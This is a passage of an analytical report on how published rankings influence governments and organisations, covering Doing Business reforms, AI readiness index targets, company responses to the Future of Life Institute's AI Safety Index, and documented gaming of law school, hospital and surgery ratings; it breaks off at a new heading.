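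The theory of social pressure doesn't depend much on whether these committees work, because a government that sets one up to improve its rank is already responding to the ranking. The theory would have less support if these governments wanted deregulation for its own sake. The extra places they gained per reform are evidence against that, since a government with no interest in its rank has no reason to choose the reforms that score best. But such a government could have made bigger reforms, which would also earn more places. I therefore read the figures as fairly good evidence that some governments aimed at the ranking, and as weak evidence that another government would climb by copying the committee.

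### Did publishing the ranks speed up reform?

The Bank put its first data online in 2002, covering 110 countries, added lists of the best and worst performers in 2005, and ranked every country from 2006. Doshi and colleagues compared how hard it was to start a business in 134 countries before and after 2006, using four measures. Their regressions control for each country's fixed characteristics, its previous value on the measure, its economy, its type of government and its World Bank loans. A second version adds a steady yearly trend, in case rules were already getting lighter.

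The coefficients are in logarithms. As percentages, the drop from 2006 onwards, compared with what the previous year's value would predict, is:

| Measure | Without a trend | With a trend |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital a founder must pay in | 9.7% | none |
| Cost | 10.9% | 5.1% |
| Number of procedures | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Days | 8.2% | 3.2%, not significant |

With the trend included, only cost and procedures still show a break in 2006, and both are significant only at the loose 10% level. Doshi and colleagues call the effects modest, but they would build up over time because much of each year's value carries over to the next. If the model is right, cost would end up about 15% lower and procedures about 9% lower than without the ranking.

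The gradual start probably hides part of the effect, because governments could react to the early data and lists before 2006. A more serious weakness is that the Bank began ranking all of these countries at the same time, so there is no unranked group to compare them with. Anything else that pushed many governments towards lighter rules around then would look like an effect of the ranking.

### What investors made of a rank

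Earlier studies found that countries with better Doing Business ranks receive more foreign investment. But those countries may also have better rules, and the studies can't separate the effect of the rank from the effect of the rules. Doshi and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which only the rank changed.

The study recruited 150 US investment professionals, about three-quarters of them portfolio managers, and described an unnamed emerging economy to them. Everyone saw the same four figures, taken from India: growth of 7%, inflation of 6%, unemployment of 10% and income per head of $6,000. One group saw only these figures, a second also read that the country ranked 30th in Doing Business, and a third read that it ranked 130th. All participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to recommend investing.

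Investors who saw the rank of 30 scored 1.13 points higher than those who saw 130. Most of that difference came from the bad rank. Investors who saw no rank scored 0.98 points higher than those who saw 130 and only 0.15 points lower than those who saw 30, a gap that could easily be chance. The penalty for a bad rank is less certain than the paper's text suggests. It shrinks to 0.59 points, with a p-value of about 0.10, after adjusting for factors such as the investors' experience and strategy.

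If real investors think this way, a government near the bottom of the ranking has much more to lose than one in the middle has to gain by climbing. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because the rank was one of only five facts, whereas an investor with real money at stake would have hundreds. Doshi and colleagues say they haven't shown that a high rank brings in investment. But the result does support the belief ministers kept expressing, that investors notice the ranking.

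In a separate experiment on voters, Indian citizens all learned that their country ranked 130th, but the rank they saw for China varied. Those who saw a high rank for China attached more importance to India's own rank. This fits Kelley and Simmons's emphasis on comparison, since India's rank was the same for everyone.

### India

Narendra Modi used India's poor rank against the governing Congress Party in his campaign. He became prime minister in 2014 and promised to take the country from 130th to 50th, later raising the goal to 30th. About a month after he announced the effort, the department in charge published 46 proposals that followed the Bank's sub-indicators almost exactly. The government cut the time to register a business from 27 days to one, put licence applications online and simplified trade documents. Officials also lobbied the Bank's team for a better score.

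Modi then copied the method at home. The central government agreed a 98-point plan with the states and, with the Bank's help, ranked them on how well they carried it out. In one edition, states led by Modi's party took seven of the top ten places, which may mean they cooperated more or that the ranking favoured them. Before an election in Bihar, his finance minister told voters that the state ranked 21st and Gujarat, which Modi used to run, ranked first.

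When India rose thirty places in the World Bank's Doing Business ranking and entered the top 100, Prime Minister Narendra Modi devoted a major speech to the rise, although economic growth had just slowed to a three-year low. The opposition leader Rahul Gandhi replied that the government should ask Indians whether business had become easier for them.

Doshi and colleagues accept that Modi would have been a reformer without the ranking. India is therefore poor evidence that a ranking can make an unwilling government reform, but much better evidence that a ranking can determine which reforms a willing government chooses. Registration time fell to one day because the Bank counted the days registration took. Modi also found the ranking useful for putting pressure on his own officials and on state governments, while voters and investors put pressure on him.

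### Did the reforms bring investment and growth?

The Independent Evaluation Group counts 2,960 improvements to business rules in 184 economies across the editions from 2010 to 2020, or about 16 per economy. It treats the claim that such improvements lead to economic development as a hypothesis that needs testing.

The favourable evidence is mostly correlation. Besides the studies of foreign investment, researchers have found that more new firms start in countries where the Bank rates starting a business as easier. These findings would look much the same whether good rules brought growth, investors simply trusted the rank, or well-run countries did well on everything. Modi credited his reforms with record investment, but no one can say how much India would have attracted without them.

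The reforms may also have achieved less than the ranks implied. The Bank scored how much regulation burdened private firms but not how it benefited anyone else, so a country could climb by dropping a rule that protected workers or the environment. And changes in the law did not always affect firms in practice. Some firms got permits faster in badly ranked countries than in well-ranked ones.

Doshi and colleagues looked for gaming in several ways and found no systematic evidence of it, but they did not try to judge whether the reforms were good. The evidence that Doing Business changed laws is therefore much stronger than the evidence that those changes raised incomes.

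### Target ranks in AI indices

Several governments now treat the Government AI Readiness Index, the Oxford Insights ranking, the way others treated Doing Business. Uzbekistan is the clearest case. The President of Uzbekistan's *Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies until 2030* (2024) lists the country as 87th, sets targets of 75th in 2026, 65th in 2028 and 50th in 2030, and names the ministries responsible. Its action plan also gives a new AI centre and a research institute the job of improving the country's place in international AI rankings. It sets deadlines of May 2025 for engaging foreign experts and September for proposals. The centre also has other work, such as helping to set up a computing cluster.

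A booklet from the government portal Gov.uz (2025) shows how closely officials read the index. It breaks down the country's 2023 score, compares it with the score of Kazakhstan, which ranked 15 places higher, and concludes that 80% of the indicators for the technology sector need urgent action. According to Gov.uz's *Uzbekistan Advances 25 Positions in Global AI Readiness Ranking* (2026), the government has also worked since 2024 with Oxford Insights itself, which assessed the country's AI potential and recommended improvements. The World Bank also had a team that advised governments on reforms linked to its indicators.

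Uzbekistan came 70th in the 2024 edition and 62nd in the 2025 edition, so it has already passed its target for 2028. Its ministry announced the result in Gov.uz's *Uzbekistan has risen 25 places in two years* (2025). President Shavkat Mirziyoyev had already used the country's rank to appeal to a foreign audience, much as Modi did. In a message to an international forum, he cited the earlier rise of 17 places while asking for support for a new global centre in Uzbekistan, according to Kun.uz's *Uzbekistan rises in global AI readiness and e-government rankings* (2025).

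The website of the President of Uzbekistan credits the specialised centre for the country's 17-place rise. This is doubtful because the rise came between the 2023 and 2024 editions, and the action plan didn't require the ministry to send the centre's founding document to the Cabinet until March 2025. The next eight places are hard to interpret because Oxford Insights changed the index's framework before the 2025 edition. The change also means that the officials responsible for reaching 50th place are now aiming at a different measure from the one in the strategy they are carrying out.

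A more likely explanation for a quick rise is that governments can write policy faster than they can build an industry. *Uzbekistan improves position in Government AI Readiness Index 2025* (Ismailov, 2026) reports that the country scored more than 80 points for policy capacity and 79 for governance, but only 46 for AI infrastructure and 39 for development and diffusion. Vietnam similarly rose 14 places to 62nd in 2021, the year it issued its first national AI strategy, and a ministry official told VnExpress that the strategy was the reason (*Vietnam climbs 14 places in AI readiness ranking*). Its rank then changed less, to 55th in 2022 and 59th in 2023 (DTiNews, *Vietnam Government's ranked 59th in AI readiness*), perhaps because a country can issue its first strategy only once.

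A government can also set a target that takes little effort to reach. The Investor's *Thailand accelerates implementation of national AI strategy* reports that the country's 2022–2027 AI strategy aimed to move it from 59th in 2021 to the top 50 by 2025. Thailand scored about 63.0 points in 2023, calculated from the scores in AITIF's *Thailand's AI Report Card*, from a Thai government site. Russia ranked 38th that year with 62.9, so Thailand must have met its target two years early.

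Vietnam seems to have moved away from naming an index in its AI goals. *The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence Research, Development and Application Through 2030* (2021), from Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology, aimed for the top four in Southeast Asia and the top 50 in the world without naming a ranking. A later draft called for a place in the top 30 of the Government AI Readiness Index by 2030, according to Việt Nam News' *AI expected to contribute 6% of Việt Nam's GDP by 2030*. The government approved the new strategy on 28 August 2026. Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam targets ASEAN AI hub status by 2030* (2026) and the State Bank of Vietnam's *Việt Nam hướng đến nhóm 10 quốc gia dẫn đầu châu Á* (2026) both describe the goal as a place among Southeast Asia's top three in AI research and development, and neither mentions an index. A goal that isn't tied to an index is harder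 to check and leaves ministries freer to decide what to improve.

Governments can also choose which ranking to talk about. The website of Uzbekistan's president claims first place in Central Asia, based on the Oxford Insights ranking. *Uzbekistan ranks lowest in Central Asia in Global AI Readiness Index* (Kun.uz, November 2024) reported on a different index, which put the country level with Tajikistan in 123rd place, far behind Kazakhstan in 48th. Doing Business was so dominant that few governments could point to another ranking instead.

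This evidence shows that governments want better AI ranks, but not yet that the ranks have changed much policy. The index position is the last of ten numbered targets in Uzbekistan's strategy, after targets such as open data, trained specialists and laboratories, which a government might want anyway. In July 2026 the country launched a supercomputer, and within a month 90% of its capacity was in use, according to the President of Uzbekistan's *Priority tasks defined for the development of the artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2026). The supercomputer may well help the country's rank, but that much demand is reason enough to build one. Nobody has yet compared the reforms of governments that chase an AI readiness ranking with those of governments that don't, as Doshi and colleagues did for Doing Business.

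### No targets for safety

No government appears to have set itself a target rank in an index of AI safety. Uzbekistan's action plan calls for drafting documents on ethical rules for AI and the protection of personal data, but it sets no target for a safety score. Uzbekistan scored under 40 on the readiness index's resilience pillar in the edition in which it rose to 62nd overall.

The theory of social pressure suggests two reasons for the gap. The first is that none of the main country indices is chiefly about safety. The second is who uses the rankings. Ministers tried to climb the Doing Business ranking because they thought investors were watching, and an investor choosing where to put a data centre has good reason to ask about electricity, skills and computing power. Voters and neighbouring governments have more reason than investors to ask whether the country has a plan for an AI system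 that escapes its developer's control, but they have no well-known annual ranking to consult.

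## What AI companies have done since they were first graded

AI companies, unlike governments, are regularly ranked on safety. The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since December 2024. In that time, several companies answered its survey for the first time, two more published safety frameworks, and one published part of its whistleblowing policy. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, takes these changes as a sign that the Index works. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, he said the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions".

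The effect of an Index grade on a company is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done over the same months if nobody had graded it. Nobody can observe what it would have done, so researchers look for something similar to compare it with. This is difficult because the Index covers nine companies at most, and California, New York and the European Union were all writing safety rules for the same companies while the Institute was grading them.

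### Four editions of grades

The scores come from Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025 Edition* (2025) and Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026):

| Company | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
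| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

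The six companies graded in all four editions averaged 1.25, then 1.57, 1.74 and 1.63. The largest rise came between the first two editions, when the method also changed most. The Institute cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33 and regrouped them, and two of the seven reviewers left and one joined.

Anthropic's rise from C to C+ between those editions is weak evidence that the company changed its conduct, because the net gain came entirely from two domains that the Institute had rebuilt. Anthropic's score rose by 0.51, or about 3.06 points summed over the six domains. Its governance mark went from 2.42 to an A-, and its transparency mark from 1.63 to an A-. An A- is worth at least 3.7, so these two domains added at least 1.28 + 2.07 = 3.35 points, and Anthropic's marks in the other four must have fallen slightly in total. The Institute's changes to the two domains included dropping the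 mission statement and the board of directors as separate governance indicators and moving lobbying from transparency to governance.

The fairest comparison is between the December 2025 and July 2026 grades, because the Institute kept all 35 indicators and added only two. Seven of the eight companies lost points, and Meta gained. The new indicators don't explain the decline, because both are in the Current Harms domain, where four companies' letter grades rose and two fell.

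Even this comparison is noisy, because two reviewers left the panel and one joined. DeepSeek's score, for example, rose by 0.65 in the second half of 2025 and fell by 0.55 in the first half of 2026, though it had no published safety framework at any point. The rise followed a warning in the July 2025 edition that the method might be unfair to Chinese companies, and two new reviewers joined the panel at the same time. Scores probably swing most for companies that disclose little, since reviewers have less evidence to agree on. Still, a change of 0.2 is too small to read much into.

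### Meta and xAI

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in July 2026, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta's score went up by 0.22, but it would still have come fourth with its old score of 1.10, because xAI had fallen to 0.65 and Z.ai to 0.88.

Some of Meta's improvement follows the Future of Life Institute's advice. In December 2025 the Institute told Meta to complete the survey, and Meta then did so for the first time. Meta also published a longer safety framework in April 2026. Reviewers noticed a change in its attitude to the risks of advanced AI, which they dated to a leadership reshuffle. That reshuffle could instead explain all of the improvement. Meta's grade for Current Harms, however, fell from D+ to D-, and one reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding over child safety.

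xAI failed to return the survey in 2026, having answered it for all three earlier editions. The missing reply can't directly account for much of its fall. The survey is one of ten indicators in one of six domains, so if reviewers weighted the ten equally, losing all the credit for it would cost at most

4.3 / (10 × 6) ≈ 0.07 points,

and xAI lost 0.52. The indirect cost may have been larger, because 16 of the 35 survey questions concern whistleblowing, and a company that skips them leaves reviewers with little to mark. xAI's governance grade dropped from D to F. But the Future of Life Institute also reports criticism of xAI's conduct, including reports that people used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. The fall probably reflects both worse conduct and thinner evidence.

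### Who answered the survey

What companies did is easier to compare across editions than the marks they received:

| | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies graded | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Answered the survey | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Had a public whistleblowing policy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Had a public safety framework | 3 | 4, and a draft | 5 | 5 |

The survey replies are the best evidence that companies react to the Index. No law requires companies to fill in a nonprofit's questionnaire, and this one exists only because of the Index. In 2024 only xAI and Zhipu AI answered the questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta sent links to material they had already published instead of answering, and OpenAI declined to take part. All four have since answered at least once.

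Google DeepMind first replied after the Institute announced the July 2025 results in a press release, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025). The headline was only about rank, as DeepMind's score had risen from 1.55 to 1.76. Losing second place may well have encouraged DeepMind to cooperate. However, Anthropic, which had come first both times, also replied for the first time in the next edition.

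The Institute also made replying easier by cutting the survey from 85 questions to 34 after the first edition, and it has always counted participation towards the grade. In 2024 a company that didn't engage lost one grade step in one domain, or about 0.05 of its overall score. Tegmark told Axios that the replies show that companies care, though answering a questionnaire takes only some staff time and is a small commitment compared with delaying a model.

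According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI promised in its 2024 answers to write up whistleblower protections "soon" and to state its tolerance for risk in an upcoming framework. It also said it was starting interviews for a safety team. xAI published the framework in August 2025. By July 2026 it still had no public whistleblowing policy, and reviewers could find no sign of a meaningful safety team.

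### Whistleblowing policies

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, two months before the first Index, so the Index can't have caused it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that the policy came after a public row over OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements. Insiders had said the agreements appeared to require staff to ask permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI denied that this was ever the intention.

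In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their whistleblowing policies, as OpenAI had done, and counted this among the easier improvements. A year later, only Anthropic of the four had done so. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the policy covers only suspected breaches of the company's safety framework.

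The timing of Anthropic's policy fits quite well with the Index having influenced it, but a campaign and a new law may also have contributed. The recommendation came in July. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reports that by November Anthropic had said in its survey reply that it planned to share more publicly. It did so in December. Also in July, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI, 2025), a nonprofit, began a campaign for the same change, which more than 35 people and groups joined. In September, California's governor signed SB 53, an AI transparency law that extends whistleblower protections.

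AIWI calls Anthropic the first AI company to publish such a policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That seems too generous, since SB 53 was due to take effect two weeks after AIWI wrote this, though Anthropic had supported the law and may have needed little pressure. The campaign's effect is also hard to separate from the Index's, because AIWI helped the Institute research whistleblowing policies.

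Tegmark told Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, that Google's openness about its whistleblowing policy was an example of progress. Google had gone further than before by sharing details with the Institute, but it had not published the policy by July 2026. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that another AI company, which he would not name, had answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

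### Safety frameworks and the law

Three of the first six companies had safety frameworks when the Institute first graded them. Anthropic's dates from September 2023, more than a year before the first grades. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, all six had already promised to write one, so Meta and xAI were fulfilling that promise late when they published theirs in 2025. Zhipu AI has received a grade in every edition but still has no framework.

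The law is a stronger rival explanation for recent changes. SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require large developers to describe in a framework how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains similar commitments. The Future of Life Institute itself links these changes to the law, reporting that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

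In one case, a company's wording suggests that it was responding to the law rather than to the Institute's advice. In December 2025 the Institute advised Anthropic to replace vague thresholds with quantitative ones. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, dated March 2026, counts a risk as systemic if a single incident could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. These are essentially the figures in the three state laws. The Institute repeated its advice in July, so it evidently didn't think Anthropic had followed it.

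The Index also contains a rough test of how much the law matters. The Institute includes a domain on existential safety partly because the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address it. If grades alone moved companies, this domain should have improved along with the one on safety frameworks. For the five companies that now have frameworks, the average of the printed letters changed as follows:

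| Domain | Dec 2024 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Frameworks | 0.54 | 1.94 | +1.40 |
| Existential Safety | 0.60 | 0.72 | +0.12 |

The companies improved much more where legislators were also pushing them. Some of the gap must exist because some tasks are harder, since a company can write a framework in a few months but nobody yet knows how to control a system far more capable than people. The change of indicators may also have raised the grades for frameworks. However, difficulty doesn't explain why so few companies published their whistleblowing policies. Publishing an existing policy is easy, yet only one of the four companies the Institute asked had done it a year later, and only in part.

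### The retreat from pause commitments

The Future of Life Institute reports that the four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all weakened or abandoned their pause commitments, which are promises to stop developing or releasing a model that reaches a stated danger threshold. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that the Index makes companies safer.

Anthropic's change is the best documented. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into safety levels and set the protections each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix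 called "Commitments Related to Competitors". One of the Institute's reviewers described the change as a move from a unilateral pause to "consideration" of one that depends on what competitors do.

Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic blamed the change on "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its word, and that some of them concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth much.

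For the other three companies, the main evidence is the judgement of the Institute's reviewers. They wrote that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backslid. They also said that OpenAI's framework leaves room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. But the current version of OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and two earlier editions of the Index had already graded it.

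The grades gave companies little reason to keep their promises. OpenAI's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from D- to C in the edition after it revised its framework. Anthropic's rose from C+ to B- in the edition after it dropped its pause commitment, and its overall score fell by only 0.01. Reviewers had reasons for the higher grade, because they considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed and it now provides for regular risk reports and outside review. In 2024 "conditional pauses" was a separate indicator, but since July 2025 the Safety Frameworks domain has had four broader indicators. A company can therefore make up for a weaker promise to pause by describing its risks more thoroughly.

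The Institute says it publishes the Index to counterbalance competitive pressure, but companies gave in to that pressure on the commitment that would burden them most. They might have retreated sooner or further without the Index, and its effect is as hard to establish for failures as for successes.

The same companies now say they would support a pause under certain conditions. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced systems, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. None of the companies offered to pause first. According to the Future of Life Institute, all these statements depend on several leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms that others could verify.

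### What companies say about their grades

Companies have said very little in public about their grades. Mistral, which got an F, seems to be the only one that has responded directly. It told Axios that the Index penalises companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because their customers decide which safety controls to add. It also said that letting "a handful of companies" decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone is itself a risk.

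Mistral has a point about some indicators. One rewards companies for preventing customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard to do once the weights are public. But Mistral has no published safety framework or whistleblowing policy, and it could publish both without changing how it releases its models. Meta, which had also released open-weight models, had a safety framework by 2025.

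No company appears to have cited its grade in advertising, recruitment or a share offering. C+ is a weak grade, but the
leader could advertise that it came first without mentioning it. Law schools expected applicants to see their rank, and ministers quoted their countries' Doing Business rank in speeches. The AI companies' apparent silence suggests that they don't expect customers or investors to care about the Index, since the leader would otherwise have a reason to mention its rank. They may still discuss the grades privately, as Tegmark says.

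### Evidence from other ratings

Research on environmental ratings offers a better comparison than the Index can. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) studied several hundred American companies and the ratings that a research firm called KLD sold to socially responsible investors. Because KLD had expanded its coverage, some companies received their first rating at a time they hadn't chosen, while others had none. Companies with poor first ratings later improved their environmental performance more than companies with better ratings or no rating. The response was stronger among companies that could improve cheaply or had more to gain.

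Chatterji and Toffel measured improvement by the toxic emissions that companies have to report to the US government, not by the next rating, so a company couldn't look better in their data just by publishing a policy. Some of the improvement may still have come from heavy polluters having more left to cut.

The AI companies with the best first grades have improved more than those with the worst, which is almost the opposite of what happened among the companies KLD rated. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the best grades in December 2024, and their average score has since risen by 0.65. The average for the three companies with the worst scores, Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI, has risen by only 0.11, and all of that came from Meta. One possible reason for the difference is that investors used KLD's ratings to choose shares, while nobody has shown that they use the AI Safety Index this way.

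The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives clearer evidence that evaluators can get companies to disclose new information. Its average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024 on the same 100 indicators. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports about themselves, and each company disclosed previously unpublished information on about 17 indicators on average. The companies wrote these reports for the index, so the new disclosures were mostly due to it. By the 2025 edition, though, a few companies had stopped disclosing some information, so disclosures made at an evaluator's request may not last.

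### A comparison that could isolate the effect

The Institute could randomise which advice it publishes, because there are too few companies to learn much by randomising which ones it grades. Suppose its staff listed twelve practical improvements for each of nine companies, 108 in all, published a random half, and sealed the rest until the next edition. Both halves would concern the same companies, under the same laws and competition. If the companies then made 20 of the 54 published improvements and 10 of the 54 sealed ones, publishing the advice would have led to about 10 extra improvements.

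This design would require the Institute to hold back safety advice for six months, and companies could guess some of that advice from the list of indicators. It would also measure the effect of the advice rather than the effect of the grade.

Comparing graded companies with companies outside the Index would come closer to measuring the grade's effect. SaferAI has rated the safety frameworks of twelve companies, including some that the Institute doesn't grade, such as Cohere. If it rated all twelve against the same criteria every year, researchers could check whether frameworks improve faster at the companies in the Index. They would need to compare companies subject to the same laws and account for the Institute's selection of leading developers, which attract more attention anyway.

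Mistral received its first grade, an F, in July 2026, so its record before that date could serve as a baseline. But if it publishes a safety framework next year, the EU's AI Act would explain that at least as well as the grade would. A reply to the Institute's next survey would be easier to attribute to the Index.

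## Raising a score without improving what it measures

A company can raise its score by becoming safer, or by finding a way to score better without becoming safer. In the law school study, Espeland and Sauder define gaming as manipulating rules and numbers in ways that are unconnected to the purpose behind them, or even undermine it. A school that games a ranking improves its figure for a factor in the formula without improving what that factor is meant to measure.

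There is no sharp line between gaming a ranking and other strategies for raising a score. US News gave law schools credit for rejecting a large share of their applicants, so a school could benefit from waiving its application fee to attract more of them. The waiver may bring in a gifted student who couldn't afford to apply, or hundreds of people the school expects to reject, and the letter offering it would be the same in both cases.

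Organisations often game rankings without lying. An organisation can change the facts it reports, who or what is counted, when the count takes place, or what the evaluator tests. It can also press the evaluator to change its data, as some governments did with Doing Business.

### False figures

Espeland and Sauder cite a comparison of the median entrance test scores that 177 law schools reported to US News and to the American Bar Association, which accredits them. Twenty-nine schools, about one in six, gave US News a higher median. Some may have made honest mistakes, but mistakes are unlikely to explain all 29 cases, because the association could punish a school for a false figure and the magazine had little power to do so.

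Columbia University tied for second place in US News's national ranking in September 2021. In February 2022 Michael Thaddeus, a mathematician at Columbia, published a check of the figures behind that rank. Columbia had reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students, but Thaddeus used the university's class directory to estimate the share at between 63% and 67%. In September 2022 Columbia conceded that it had relied on outdated or incorrect methods and published a figure of 57%, and US News placed it 18th. In 2025 the university agreed to pay $9 million to settle a lawsuit by students, while denying wrongdoing. Columbia attributes the false figures to error, but staff have less reason to look for errors that help their university's rank.

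US News ranked the online MBA at Temple University's business school in Philadelphia first for four years running. The school had reported that all of its new online students took the GMAT, a standard admission test, when only about a fifth had. The false figure avoided a penalty, because US News marked down the average test scores of programmes where fewer than three-quarters of students had taken a test. Prosecutors said a statistics professor had also worked backwards from the published rankings to find which figures would raise the school's place. In November 2021, a jury found that the former dean, Moshe Porat, had acted with intent and convicted him of conspiracy and wire fraud. A judge later sentenced him to 14 months in prison and a $250,000 fine.

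### Who counts, and when

Law schools could also raise their median test score without reporting anything false. US News at first counted only full-time students, so some schools moved applicants with weak scores into part-time programmes. In 2009 the magazine prevented this by counting part-time students too. The change also lowered the figures of schools that had long run evening classes for people with jobs and had never used them to hide weak scores.

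Timing can have the same effect. In 2011 David Segal of the *New York Times* reported that Georgetown's law school had offered unemployed graduates temporary work at $20 an hour, starting on 1 February. US News asked how many graduates had jobs in mid-February. Georgetown said it wanted to help people in a bad job market, and the offer may have both helped them and raised the school's employment figure.

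The English health service of the early 2000s shows several of these tactics used on a single target. The government gave each hospital and ambulance trust between zero and three stars, and chief executives of trusts with zero stars could lose their jobs. Ambulances had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. In an accurate record, the number of calls falls smoothly as response times get longer, but in a corrected one it jumps just below eight minutes and drops just above. Trusts also differed in when they started the clock and in which emergencies they classed as life-threatening. The share of emergency calls in that class ranged from under 10% to over 50%, which is too wide a range to be explained by real differences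 between patients.

Hospitals had four hours to admit emergency patients or treat and discharge them. Bevan and Hood describe hospitals that kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were ready to start timing them, and others that cancelled operations and brought in extra staff while waits were being measured. In the official figures for 2004–05, 96% of patients spent less than four hours in the department, but in a survey of patients only 77% said they had. Patients may misremember, and they probably count from when they arrive, but a 19-point gap is hard to explain by memory alone.

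Bevan and Hood argue in a companion article, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, that once gaming is possible, neither the government nor the public can tell what it means when a hospital meets a target. All may be well, or the hospital may have neglected unmeasured care, technically met the target without serving its purpose, or hidden a failure in the data.

The targets still seem to have improved care. Bevan (2009), in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, answered no because he thought they had brought real improvements. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper et al., 2010) compared England with Scotland, which didn't adopt the English regime, and found that the targets reduced hospital waiting times in England without measurable harm to patients' health or to less closely watched care. Patients did wait less, but some trusts cheated,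 so the official figures probably exaggerated the improvement.

### Georgia and the imaginary firm

Doing Business scored the rules that would apply to a standard imaginary firm, usually in a country's largest city. A government could therefore raise its score by making things easier for that firm without helping real ones. Georgia rose from 112th place in the 2006 edition to 37th in the 2007 edition and 18th in the 2008 edition.

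The geographer Sam Schueth argues that Georgia achieved this climb partly by choosing reforms that would raise its score. Contractors working for the US aid agency helped the government choose them, and over the same years the country stayed near 90th in the World Economic Forum's competitiveness ranking. That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Forum also scores schools, roads and market size, which no government can transform in two years. Georgia also cut the number of taxes from 21 to a handful, and firms reported in surveys that they paid far fewer bribes. It seems that Georgia aimed its reforms at the index and that many of them were genuine. There is still dispute over how much of the 94-place climb real firms would have noticed.

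### A surgeon who declines the sickest patients

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass operations, adjusted for how ill the patients were. But surgeons who see the patients know things about them that the adjustment leaves out.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 ordinary patients, of whom 2% die, and on 10 very sick ones, of whom 20% die. The formula underestimates how ill the 10 are and expects 12% of them to die. It predicts

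90 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.12 = 3.0 deaths,

and the surgeon has 3.8, or 27% too many. If she turns the 10 away, she has 1.8 deaths against a prediction of 1.8, and her record becomes exactly average without any change in her skill. By Espeland and Sauder's definition this is gaming. But it could also be good medicine, if the 10 go to a colleague who is better at hard cases.

In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) estimated the net effect by comparing elderly patients in the two states with those in the rest of the country between 1987 and 1994. The death rate among surgical patients could fall because surgery improved or because surgeons chose healthier patients. The researchers therefore also followed everyone who reached hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, because surgeons could not choose who was in that group.

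After publication, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became healthier relative to those elsewhere. Their hospital spending in the year before the operation, a rough sign of illness, fell by about 4 to 5%. Patients also ended up in hospitals better suited to them, so the benign explanation is partly right. But overall, heart attack patients cost more to treat and had worse outcomes, especially the sicker ones. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards harmed patients, at least in the short run.

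Peterson and colleagues (1998) read New York's record differently. They found that deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% among the state's elderly patients from 1987 to 1992, against 19% nationally, and that New Yorkers had not begun leaving the state for surgery. But these death rates cover only people who had the operation, so they can't rule out that surgeons avoided sick patients. Dranove and colleagues' later study set out to detect this and is the better guide to it, but it covers only the first few years, and surgeons who improve because of a bad score may need longer than that.

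### A policy that comes before the practice

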